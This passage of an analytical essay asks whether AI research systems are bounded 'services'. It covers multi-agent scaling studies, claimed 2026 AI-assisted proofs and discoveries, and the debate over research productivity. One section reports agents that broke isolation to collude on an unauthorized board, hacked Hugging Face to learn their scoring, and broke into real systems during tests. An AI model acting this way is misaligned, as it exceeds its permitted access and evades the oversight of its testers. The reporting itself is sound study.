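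Meyerson and colleagues took division about as far as it can go. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 2<sup>20</sup> − 1 moves, a little over a million. They gave each move to a separate call to a language model, which saw only the current position, the previous move and the general strategy. For each move, the system collected answers until one was *k* votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability *p*, and all wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the chance of getting all *s* moves right is

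[1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>]<sup>−*s*</sup>.

For *p* = 99.9%, a system without voting would have essentially no chance of reaching the end, while one with *k* = 3 would have a chance of about 99.9%. In the actual run, gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, made every move correctly. The expected cost grows only slightly faster than the total number of steps, but exponentially with the number of steps given to each agent.

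This is good evidence that bounded systems can carry out enormous projects, but the researchers supplied the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish "execution" from "insight" and tested only execution. They leave open whether some important problems can't be broken into such small steps, or would take too much computation to break down correctly.

Working out how to divide a task can be the hard part. Anchan and Sen cite a comparison in which a division of labor designed by experts raised GPT-5's score on one task from 57.0 to 96.5. The automated methods for organizing agents failed on that task, and on almost every other task they did worse than taking the most common of several answers from one model.

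### Which tasks gain and which lose

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the broadest comparison. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design, and gave single agents and small teams the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. The changes in this table are relative to the single agent's average score.

| Task | Single agent | Best team design | Worst team design |
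|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in a Minecraft world | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The financial questions had parts that agents could work on at the same time. One agent read the news, another went through company filings, and a third looked at operations. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depended on the one before. A single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting it. Teams of agents assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. They used up their budget on messages.

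On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. Adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent already succeeded about 45% of the time. That threshold is rough because the statistical model behind it explains less than half of the variation. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also now well behind the frontier. If the threshold holds, better models will make teams less useful for routine work, while unsolved research problems will stay in the range where teams can help.

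This evidence suggests that dividing the work should help a lot with screening a million candidate alloys, and should hurt when working out a theory in which every line depends on the last. But the single agent that did best in Minecraft was also a service, with a task, a budget and a stopping point. So although the experiment is evidence against splitting that task, it isn't evidence that the task needed an open-ended agent.

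Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, used tasks that look more like research, including formal proofs, structural design and writing faster code for graphics chips. Each agent worked for 12 hours, and an automatic scorer rated its results. They compared the best result from 100 agents working alone with the best from ten teams of ten. The teams won on 10 of 12 tasks. The best team scored 54.8 out of 100 on putting a proof of Carleson's theorem into a form that a computer can check, and the best lone agent scored 19.0.

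On four of the tasks they also tried a single team of 100, and it lost to the ten small teams every time, by 8% to 30%. Their explanation is that with *B* agents in teams of size *k*, the best score is roughly

μ<sub>k</sub> + σ<sub>k</sub>√(2 ln(*B*/*k*)),

where μ<sub>k</sub> is the average score of one team and σ<sub>k</sub> measures how much scores vary between teams. Sharing discoveries raises the average, but larger teams mean fewer separate attempts, and when everyone is on one team the second term is zero. Large teams also tend to converge on one idea. The evidence on very large teams is thin, though, with between one and five runs for each size.

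Some of these results support Ngo's view. The successful teams had no division of labor. Every agent saw the whole problem, worked on whatever it chose and posted notes to a shared forum. When the researchers replaced the forum with a manager that assigned the work, the teams did worse on all three tasks than agents working alone. On one task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while unmanaged teams averaged 76.5.

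On the other hand, there was little sign that a problem needs a single agent to work on it for a long time. On the one task where Wang and colleagues varied session length, doubling it from six hours to 12 raised an agent's average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents sharing notes for six hours each, at the same cost, raised it by 5.4 points. The models were fairly small, and stronger ones might use the extra time better. The method also relies on an automatic scorer, and there usually isn't one for a new theory in physics.

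A few other results help to locate the limits:

- In *WybeCoder* (2026), a system that writes programs along with proofs that they work, splitting a problem into subgoals let one attempt make good use of extra computing for much longer. Starting a second attempt became the better choice only after about 1,200 calls to the model, compared with about 22 for an agent that worked in sequence.
- For the AI research agents in *AIRA_2* (2026), the best number of subagents grew with the square root of the computing budget, so doubling the budget called for about 1.4 times as many. The paper attributes this to its particular design.
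- In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), the computing cost per agent in building web applications was lowest with about eight agents and rose beyond that.
- Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, found that a strong lead with cheap planners got 47.5% of the improvement of an all-strong team for 13.9% of the extra cost. Cheap models in the role of implementers made results worse.

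The last of these weakens Ngo's dilemma a little, because a good team can include some weak services. The dilemma remains, though, since the lead and the implementers still had to be strong.

### Work that nobody owns

Divided systems can also fail because no part is responsible for a particular problem. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. No program could do both, so the experiment measured which goal the agents sacrificed. In one condition, a single agent did the whole job. In the other, a manager agent split it into eight modules and gave each to a different programmer agent, all running on the same model.

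With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other strong models and at most about 5 for two weaker ones. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so one could not have predicted the team's behavior from the single agent's.

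The agents in teams were less likely to test the assembled program, and when they noticed that it was missing sick patients, they were more likely to ignore this or treat it as somebody else's job. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but much less of it in the news task. Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and to give one programmer responsibility for the whole program, with authority to change any module.

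The experiment was about safety trade-offs, but a research team could easily miss a discovery in the same way. If an anomaly shows up only when someone puts two results together, finding it may not be part of anyone's task. The remedy did require one agent to look at the whole, as Ngo would expect, but this was itself a task that the manager could assign and that ended with the project.

### Unable, or only less efficient?

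None of these experiments found a research task that services can't do. Where teams did worse, they usually still succeeded some of the time, and repetition can make up for a low success rate if someone can recognize a good answer. If we assume for simplicity that attempts in the Minecraft experiment are independent, a single agent that succeeds 57% of the time needs four attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. The worst team, which succeeds 17% of the time, needs 17 attempts, but it can still do the task. Repetition would be useless only if dividing the problem reduced the chance of success to zero, as it might for an idea that depends on seeing everything together.

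The client can give all of a problem like that to one service, since a bounded task can be any size. Human history gives some idea of how large such a task would have to be. Every scientist so far has had a working life of a few decades and has learned what earlier scientists knew mostly from teachers and written records, so no discovery so far has needed a single mind to work on it for longer than a career. Later discoveries might, but neither Ngo nor Shah gives an example, and a machine could do far more thinking in the same number of years.

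I therefore take the objection to be about efficiency and safety, and not about what services can ultimately discover.

The drawback of such large services is that they come close to being agents. A service that spends ten years on one problem and adjusts to every surprise "wants" to solve it in Soares's sense, at least until its term ends. People would be relying on the service to stop at its deadline, stay within its budget, and have the goal they gave it. A civilization that found this too dangerous could cap the size of its services, but then it couldn't solve any problem that requires a larger one.

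## What have AI research systems achieved so far, and are they services?

Most experiments on dividing tasks used problems that someone already knew how to solve. In 2026, AI systems also solved previously unsolved problems, including the most famous one in mathematics. How people organized that work is evidence about whether services can do original research and whether the systems doing it still count as services.

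### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a function called the zeta function equals zero. If it is true, the number of primes below any given size stays about as close as it could to a simple estimate. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found by working with the company's model Claude. Few people expected it so soon. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

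Alpöge chose the problem and much of the early route. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his announcement, in which he says that he had the two of them combine two quite different ideas from a simplified setting, and that he found the right full-scale version of that setting. Claude then did more and more of the work and "far outpaced" him near the end. His example is a step that chains together constructions known as theta lifts. For a sum over the numbers up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of √*X* lifts, which is a thousand lifts when *X* is a million. Alpöge thought this would astonish other mathematicians.

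His timeline runs from October 6, when OpenAI made a related announcement, to November 16. He did not disclose how much of Anthropic's computing power he used, according to Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026).

Claude had already tried the problem with less help. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that a staff member told it to "take a real stab at the Riemann hypothesis". It failed, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros satisfy the hypothesis, up from the previous best of 41.6%. Anthropic didn't expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof. Alpöge's guidance may have made the difference in November, though he may also have had a better model. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* similarly suggests that the November result seems to have needed its human guide,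 unlike other recent AI results.

Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. He didn't publish it as an ordinary paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof the next day. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independent checking programs accepted it, including two that come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof. Mathematicians therefore know that the proof is correct, although they don't yet understand it.

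The proof bears on the worry that some discoveries need one mind to hold a whole problem at once. Tao said in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between two previously unconnected areas. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. A project with a definite end produced the proof in weeks. But Alpöge supplied the original pairing of ideas, so the proof is better evidence of what a person and a service can do together than of what services can do alone.

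### Navier–Stokes

OpenAI's agents seem to have worked with less guidance on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that they can break down in finite time, when a smooth flow develops a singularity.

OpenAI's researchers chose the problem partly because of gossip. In statements that Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes, the company says it heard on September 1 that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. It then set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones and a few other problems. The agents had a proof of Navier–Stokes about 88 hours later, and another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to put it into Lean and verify it. OpenAI put the number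 of agents at 10,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest...*

Those agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. The whole effort used about 300 billion tokens, which Willison says would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the work on Navier–Stokes would cost about $6.5 million. More than half the tokens went to the other problems, and the remaining Millennium problems stayed open.

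The rumor turned out to be about Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, who had worked on related problems for almost a year using both Claude and OpenAI's software. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before it was public, and that the proofs differ significantly. The company could not rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

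In October OpenAI released hundreds more results at once. Torres cites a count of 377, most of them from a single prompt, while Williams gives 706 significant results. Typing in a problem and getting back a proof is very close to Drexler's picture of a client placing an order.

### Physics, biology and AI itself

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. A world expert could typically solve each in a day or less. One problem concerned a black hole-like object in four-dimensional spacetime. A physicist had to find an earlier paper about a five-dimensional version, adapt its equations and solve them numerically, which took one of that paper's authors about a day.

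Each AI system worked alone on each problem, with no hints and usually an eight-hour limit. A program then compared its final answer with the expert's. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of $2.33. It still solved 46 without access to the internet. Several of its answers looked wrong at first, but the experts then found mistakes in their own solutions. The researchers ran each system only once, so a difference of a few problems may not mean much.

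Existing techniques could solve these problems. Chandra and colleagues note that AI agents working autonomously have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system with repeated DNA sequences like those of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. One agent noticed the repeats by reading the DNA directly, according to Constantin (2026) in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says the company's scientists gave "only high-level direction". The scientists set up their own laboratory to test such findings, but as of early October nobody knew what the enzymes do.

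Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, doubts that Claude made the discovery first. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reported that he called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't read them, as The Irish Times (2026) reported in *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

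If Mestre is right about the guidance, the agents quickly searched an area that people already thought was worth exploring. That would still be a useful service, but it would provide little evidence about whether services can decide where to search.

An early case of AI improving AI is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues described in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). Engineers give the system a program and an automatic way to score it. Google's Gemini models propose many changes, the system runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. After days of automated work, AlphaEvolve sped up one part of the software for training Gemini by 23% on average, which cut total training time by 1%. That part must have taken up only about a twentieth of the total. Gemini models had helped make the training of later Gemini models faster,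 but no model had rewritten itself.

### The case for calling them services

In all of this work, people outside the system set the task. Each task also ended, usually when the agents had an answer or ran out of time. Developers still freeze a model like GPT-6 Astra before they release it, which keeps learning and competence separate, as Drexler described.

In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years* (2023), Drexler wrote that his abstract model of how AI would develop fitted reality quite well, although large language models were far from anything he had anticipated. He pointed out that developers were already using language models to filter training data, judge other models' answers and write new training examples. AI was therefore helping to produce better AI through separate tasks, as he had said it could.

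Williams recalls that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* used the Riemann hypothesis to show how a bounded request can go wrong. Someone asks an AI agent for a proof, and it turns the solar system into computing hardware to find one. In 2026 an AI system, Claude, helped to find the proof without doing anything like this. This is only weak evidence against Bostrom's concern, because his agent was far more capable than Claude outside mathematics. But it shows that a problem this hard can be solved with help from a much less powerful system than the one he imagined.

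### The case against

The same general model can fill every role in these projects. A company might use it both to prove a theorem and to manage a team of programmers. Its developers also train it to work on its own for long periods, using tools and recovering from mistakes. This persistence, which Soares calls "wanting", makes the model more useful as a service but could also make it harder to stop.

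Some agents exceeded their assignments in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, the evaluator METR (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had communicated through an unauthorized message board. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the testers would score them.

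A service uses only the resources its client allows. These agents gave themselves extra resources because this helped with the task, so by that standard they stopped being services partway through the test. The message board is also a problem for Drexler's plan to have separate systems check one another, because the testers thought the agents were separate when they were not.

Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems during tests, in four incidents that the company reviewed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but had mistakenly connected them to the real internet. Anthropic still judged the behavior misaligned, because the models carried on recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real.

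No model in these cases showed an open-ended goal of its own. The agents used forbidden means to pursue something close to the assigned task. This is very different from a unified superintelligent agent with plans for the distant future, but the limits that Drexler's model relies on still failed.

On balance, the systems that did the research in 2026 were services, but mainly because of how people used them. Drexler's translator is a service because it can do little except translate, whereas Claude is a service as long as people give it a limited job and enforce the limits. People could put the same model into a much less limited system without further research.

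### Which predictions held

Drexler's account of how AI would improve AI has held up best. Many systems each automate part of the work, and AlphaEvolve is a typical example. His distinction between learning and competence still applies to individual models, but Shah's objection to it now looks stronger because thousands of agents in the Navier–Stokes project exchanged millions of messages over several days. The group could therefore accumulate knowledge even if no model changed.

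Drexler expected many specialized services, even within a single engineering project, and so far he has mostly been wrong. GPT-6 Astra answered questions across 11 areas of theoretical physics, including fluids, particle physics and cosmology, and Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. Ngo's prediction that one system would have most of the useful faculties has been more accurate.

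Drexler's claim that people want particular results, and have little use for agents, is harder to judge. Companies now sell "agents" and compete to make them work for longer without help, but customers mostly use them to get a particular result, such as a working program. Drexler was right about the demand but underestimated how much agency it would take to meet it.

He also said that people could guide AI research without necessarily slowing it down. In work on the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge seems to have sped up the research by supplying the starting ideas. This advantage may not last if models learn to find such ideas themselves.

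### Where research gets stuck now

Choosing the problem is one of the remaining difficulties. Chandra and colleagues say that a physicist has to build a theory, ask a good question about it, and turn the question into a calculation before their test has anything to measure. In their experience, AI agents asked for new problems dwell on details that a person might find uninteresting. Agents are also not yet good at swapping a problem that is too hard for an easier one that is just as interesting, as good researchers often do. The team calls these observations impressions and hasn't measured them.

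Agents also have trouble with some long arguments. *PHYRD* (2026), a collection of 106 problems based on published physics research, reports that the remaining failures involve theoretical structure and missing arguments as well as algebra. It also warns that a number can match the reference answer without the reasoning being valid. This limitation applies to *TheoPhysEval*, which graded only final answers.

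Outside pure theory, testing ideas seems to be a growing constraint. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., 2026) is a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech that surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, and nearly half used it every day. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages, such as testing and checking.

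A backlog of untested ideas can grow without science slowing down. Suppose a laboratory thinks of 12 ideas a month and can test ten, so its backlog grows by two. If AI doubles the number of ideas, the backlog grows by 14 a month, but the laboratory still tests ten. It may learn more than before if AI helps it pick the best ten, but it can't double its discoveries just by doubling its ideas.

The survey also relies on scientists' own accounts of their work, and people can misjudge how much time a tool saves them. Google sells AI, which could bias the results, though the finding about backlogs doesn't obviously promote it. If the scientists are roughly right, AI in most fields is still closer to an instrument than to a comprehensive set of services, since seven hours is 14% of a 50-hour week.

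### Answers that are cheap to check

Most of the successes came from work in which a computer can easily check the result, by verifying a proof line by line, comparing a number with an expert's answer, or timing a piece of software. The enzyme system is the exception. The search took less than a day, but finding out what the enzymes do requires laboratory work, which was still unfinished weeks later.

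The choice of test problems adds to this pattern. *OpenProblemBench* (2026), a set of 82 unsolved problems in mathematics and theoretical physics, includes only problems whose solutions people can check fairly clearly. That is sensible for a test, but high scores would be weak evidence of how well a system handles problems without such checks.

Easy checking also helps developers train the systems. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's view that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the development of better AI. But some things take much longer to test than others. If a training method needs a million graded attempts, a data center might get through them in days when the task is software. If each attempt is a month-long physical experiment, a thousand laboratories working in parallel would need 83 years.

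Williams raises the possibility that the ability to solve the hardest mathematical problems doesn't carry over very far beyond mathematics and programming. The evidence so far can't settle this. Even very difficult proofs aren't enough, because we would need examples of AI systems developing a new physical technology, including the experiments, failed prototypes and construction.

Simulation narrows the gap somewhat. One problem in *TheoPhysEval* concerns the flow of air or water over a flat plate, and the expected solution is to simulate the fluid on a computer and measure the patterns that form. Engineers do much the same when they design a wing. Services could therefore do a great deal of engineering before anything is built, wherever the equations are known and computers can solve them accurately enough. But simulating a new alloy inside a fusion engine would require some numbers from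 experiments that nobody has done.

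## Are ideas getting harder to find?

In many fields, keeping technology improving at the same rate now takes far more researchers than it did fifty years ago. Economists have discussed this trend since the 1990s, and it is the main evidence behind the fear that research without superintelligence would eventually stall. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) looked for the trend in computer chips, crops, medicine, individual firms and the whole US economy, and found it in almost every case.

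### Measuring research productivity

Their method starts from an accounting identity:

growth rate of technology = research productivity × research effort.

Research productivity is the growth rate divided by research effort. If 1,000 researchers once raised crop yields by 2% a year and it now takes 4,000 to do the same, research productivity has fallen by three quarters. Because this is a definition, any evidence that ideas are getting harder to find must come from how growth and effort have changed.

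Many models of economic growth assume that research productivity stays constant. In the model that won Paul Romer a Nobel Prize, a fixed number of researchers can keep an economy growing at 2% a year forever, and twice as many would make it grow at 4%.

Counting researchers ignores how much they differ in ability and how much laboratories spend on equipment. In a draft of the same study, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) instead divide research spending by the average earnings of college-educated men. A company that spends $50 million in a year when such a graduate earns $50,000 counts as having 1,000 "effective" researchers. If companies hire less talented people as research expands, those people should earn less and so add less to the total.

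### Chips, crops, medicine and firms

Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is the chip industry, where the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a pattern known as Moore's law. They added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers, and found that research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since the rate of doubling stayed about the same, research productivity must have fallen 18-fold.

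The exact increase depends on whose spending is counted. Only 8% of Intel's patents were for semiconductors by 2010, down from 75% in 1970, so much of its later research may have been unrelated to transistor density. Adjusting every company's spending for this reduces the rise in effort to 8-fold, while another reasonable method increases it to 26-fold. An article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) gave 78-fold for the same study. All of these estimates show effort rising, but the 18-fold figure is approximate.

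For crops, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compares the growth in yields with spending on research to improve them. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, yields grew steadily from 1969 to 2009, by an average of 1.5% a year, while research effort grew between 6-fold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. For cancer and heart disease, the paper measures progress as the years of life saved by falling death rates, and effort as the number of scientific papers or clinical trials.

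The table gives results from the draft by Bloom and colleagues. Ranges come from different ways of counting research effort.

| Measure of progress | Period | Yearly fall in research productivity | Years for it to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 10 |
| Corn yield | 1969–2009 | 6.2% to 9.9% | 7 to 11 |
| Wheat yield | 1969–2009 | 3.3% to 6.1% | 11 to 21 |
| Cotton yield | 1969–2009 | 3.4% fall to 1.3% rise | 21, or no fall |
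| New types of drug | 1970–2015 | 3.5% | 20 |
| Years of life saved, all cancers | 1975–2006 | 0.6% to 5.7% | 12 to 116 |
| Years of life saved, heart disease | 1968–2011 | 3.7% to 7.2% | 10 to 19 |
| Sales of listed companies | three decades | 11.1% | 6 |

Cotton is an exception on one of the two measures, and the cancer result depends heavily on whether papers or trials are the better measure of effort. In two categories of cancer research, productivity rose substantially from 1975 to the mid-1980s before it fell, so a field can get easier for a while as new methods arrive.

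The figures for companies show the steepest decline and are probably the least reliable. Bloom and colleagues treat growth in a company's sales as a sign of new ideas, though sales can change for many other reasons. Their main sample also leaves out any decade in which a company's sales shrank. When they relaxed that rule, research productivity still fell about 8-fold over three decades, compared with 9-fold in the main sample.

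### Do new fields make up for old ones?

Each technology might get harder to improve while researchers keep opening new fields, as they did in moving from steam power to electricity and then to semiconductors and gene editing. Case studies of existing technologies can't rule this out. A study of steam engines alone would have found steeply falling research productivity while technology as a whole was advancing quickly.

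Bloom and colleagues therefore also looked at the whole US economy, which should include growth from new fields. They measured progress by total factor productivity, the part of economic growth not due to increases in labor and capital. Research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, and research productivity fell 41-fold. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep the economy growing at the same pace.

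Growth fell by a factor of only about 1.8, and a 23-fold rise in research effort accounts for the rest of the 41-fold fall in research productivity (1.8 × 23 ≈ 41). The size of the fall therefore depends largely on what counts as effort. For the whole economy, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures effort by investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly research and development but also includes software, books, music and films. Some of this spending, such as film budgets, isn't expected to improve technologies like engines.

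"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" acknowledges a gap in its argument. If the whole increase in research went into improving existing products, the number of people opening new fields would have stayed small and constant, and those people might be as productive as ever. The paper considers this unlikely because no growth model explains why that number would stay fixed as the population grows. This is reasonable, but it relies on existing models and not on a count of how many researchers do each kind of work.

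### Why would discovery get harder?

Economists often describe the trend with a formula in which research productivity falls as technology improves:

growth rate of *A* = α*A*<sup>−β</sup>*S*,

where *A* is the level of technology, *S* is research effort, and α is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly discovery gets harder. If β is zero, research productivity never changes, as in Romer's model. If β is 3, it falls to an eighth of its former level each time technology doubles. For technology to keep growing at a constant rate, effort has to grow β times as fast, so with β at 3, growth of 1.5% a year requires effort to grow by 4.5% a year.

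Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of more than 3 for the US economy but only 0.2 for chips. At 0.2, each doubling of transistor density lowers research productivity by only 13%. Productivity in chip research fell quickly because density doubled so many times. Companies kept paying for more research because better chips were useful in so many industries. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, since doubling an economy's productivity is a far greater achievement than doubling the transistors on a chip.

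The simplest explanation for the pattern the formula describes is that people make the easiest discoveries first. In 1997 the economist Samuel Kortum modeled research as a search in which each attempt produces an idea of random quality, and only an idea better than all earlier ones is useful. The hundredth attempt has a one in 100 chance of being the best so far, and the thousandth a one in 1,000 chance. On average, ten attempts produce about three record-breaking ideas, 100 about five, and 1,000 seven or eight, so a steady flow of them requires more and more attempts. A new field can interrupt this pattern because it lets researchers draw from a different and possibly better pool of ideas.

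A different explanation is that newcomers have more to learn. *The Burden of Knowledge and the Death of the Renaissance Man* (Jones, 2009) found that inventors were getting older at their first patent and that research teams were growing. Jones argued that as knowledge accumulates, people need longer to reach the frontier and must specialize more narrowly to get there. If training ends at 30 instead of 25 and careers end at 65, each researcher has 35 productive years instead of 40. Narrow specialists also need larger teams to solve problems that span several fields.

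Experiments also get more expensive. In *Scientific Progress* (1978), the philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued that scientists make discoveries by observing nature under conditions they couldn't reach before, such as higher energies or lower temperatures. Once they have learned most of what they can with their present instruments, they need more powerful ones, and each upgrade costs more than the last. Ernest Lawrence's first cyclotron, a particle accelerator from about 1930, fit in one hand, while the Large Hadron Collider fills a tunnel 27 kilometers long. Rescher concluded that a constant budget would produce important discoveries at a falling rate, but he didn't think the discoveries would ever run out.

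Some explanations for falling research productivity don't depend on discoveries becoming inherently harder to make. Established companies may do "defensive" research to protect their market position instead of improving their products. A growing research workforce may also draw in people with less talent for research. A model of this effect by Ekerdt and Wu (2024) implies that the resulting fall in productivity is temporary.

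AI services would not face all of these problems. The burden of knowledge comes largely from the limits of human lifespans and memory, whereas developers can train one model in many fields and then copy it. But both AI services and a unified superintelligent agent would face the same shortage of easy discoveries as human teams, and they would need the same equipment, such as particle accelerators.

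### What counts as one idea?

In the most thorough critique of the study, *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2021), the writer Alexey Guzey and four co-authors argue that the result depends on an arbitrary choice about what one "idea" does.

The same data on chip design can imply that ideas have become harder or easier to find, depending on what each idea is assumed to add. If each idea adds a fixed percentage to the number of transistors, ideas have become 18 times harder to find, because the percentage growth rate has stayed the same since 1971 while effort has risen 18-fold. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity *rose* about 64,000-fold, because chips gained over a million times as many transistors a year in 2014 as in 1971, with only 18 times the effort. Guzey and colleagues point out that real ideas could be of either kind,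 since one improvement might shrink every component by a tenth while another removes a fixed amount of material from an edge.

They also object that Bloom and colleagues changed units between cases. For chips and crops, an idea is a percentage improvement, but for medicine it is a fixed number of years of life, because life expectancy has risen in roughly a straight line. Choosing the unit to match the past rate of progress makes the output of ideas look constant, so measured research productivity falls whenever the number of researchers rises, however fast the field is advancing.

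Bloom and colleagues had already conceded part of this. In the draft, they define an idea as whatever raises technology by a constant percentage, call this definition convenient, and say that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" In a reply that Guzey and colleagues print with their critique, they argue that linear progress supports their case, because if adding the same number of years to life expectancy each decade takes exponentially more research, exponential growth must be even harder.

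That defends the narrower claim well, but it doesn't justify the phrase "ideas are getting harder to find" as most readers would understand it. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the draft, also asked why exponential growth should be the benchmark. The OECD says in a chapter on the debate that the dispute is mainly about whether the measure is appropriate.

Space travel often depends on reaching a fixed level of performance rather than sustaining a percentage growth rate. An engine that can reach another star needs a certain exhaust speed and reliability. A civilization that improves its engines by the same amount every decade will get there if physics allows it, even though its percentage growth rate keeps falling. Whether research can reach such a threshold depends on how much effort the remaining improvements will take, while the growth rate affects only when it does.

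Guzey and colleagues also tested how easily the chip result could be overturned. Counting only semiconductor research, effort rose 8-fold. That falls to 4-fold if half of this research was for other products, such as solar cells and sensors. It falls to 1, meaning no increase, if the best engineers also left for software companies and those who remained had a quarter as many ideas each. If aging companies also became twice as slow at using ideas, it falls to one half, which would mean discovery had become easier. These three adjustments are guesses, as Guzey and colleagues acknowledge, and they don't believe the final result. The size of the decline is therefore uncertain, but the assumptions needed to reverse it must all push in the same direction.

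### Are researchers producing fewer patents?

Bloom and colleagues infer the number of ideas from economic growth. If companies kept inventing things but became worse at selling them, or customers became slower to adopt them, this method would wrongly indicate a shortage of ideas.

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) study the two stages separately. They matched US patents to Census Bureau records on nearly all American private employers from 1977 to 2021, then measured how many patents companies got for their research and how much the companies grew afterward.

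Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. In the late 1970s, doubling a company's research spending went with about 20% more patents, and by the 2010s it went with about 39% more. These are correlations, and doubling spending still went with less than double the patents, but there was no sign that returns were getting worse over time.

The studies disagree partly because they covered different companies. Bloom and colleagues' firm-level figures come from listed companies. When Fort and colleagues looked only at listed companies, they also found that patents per research dollar were lower at the end of the period than at the start. But listed companies account for a shrinking share of American patents, and manufacturers' share fell from over 70% in the 1970s to 30% in the 2010s. A study that concentrated on big industrial companies would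 have missed much of the growth in software and professional services.

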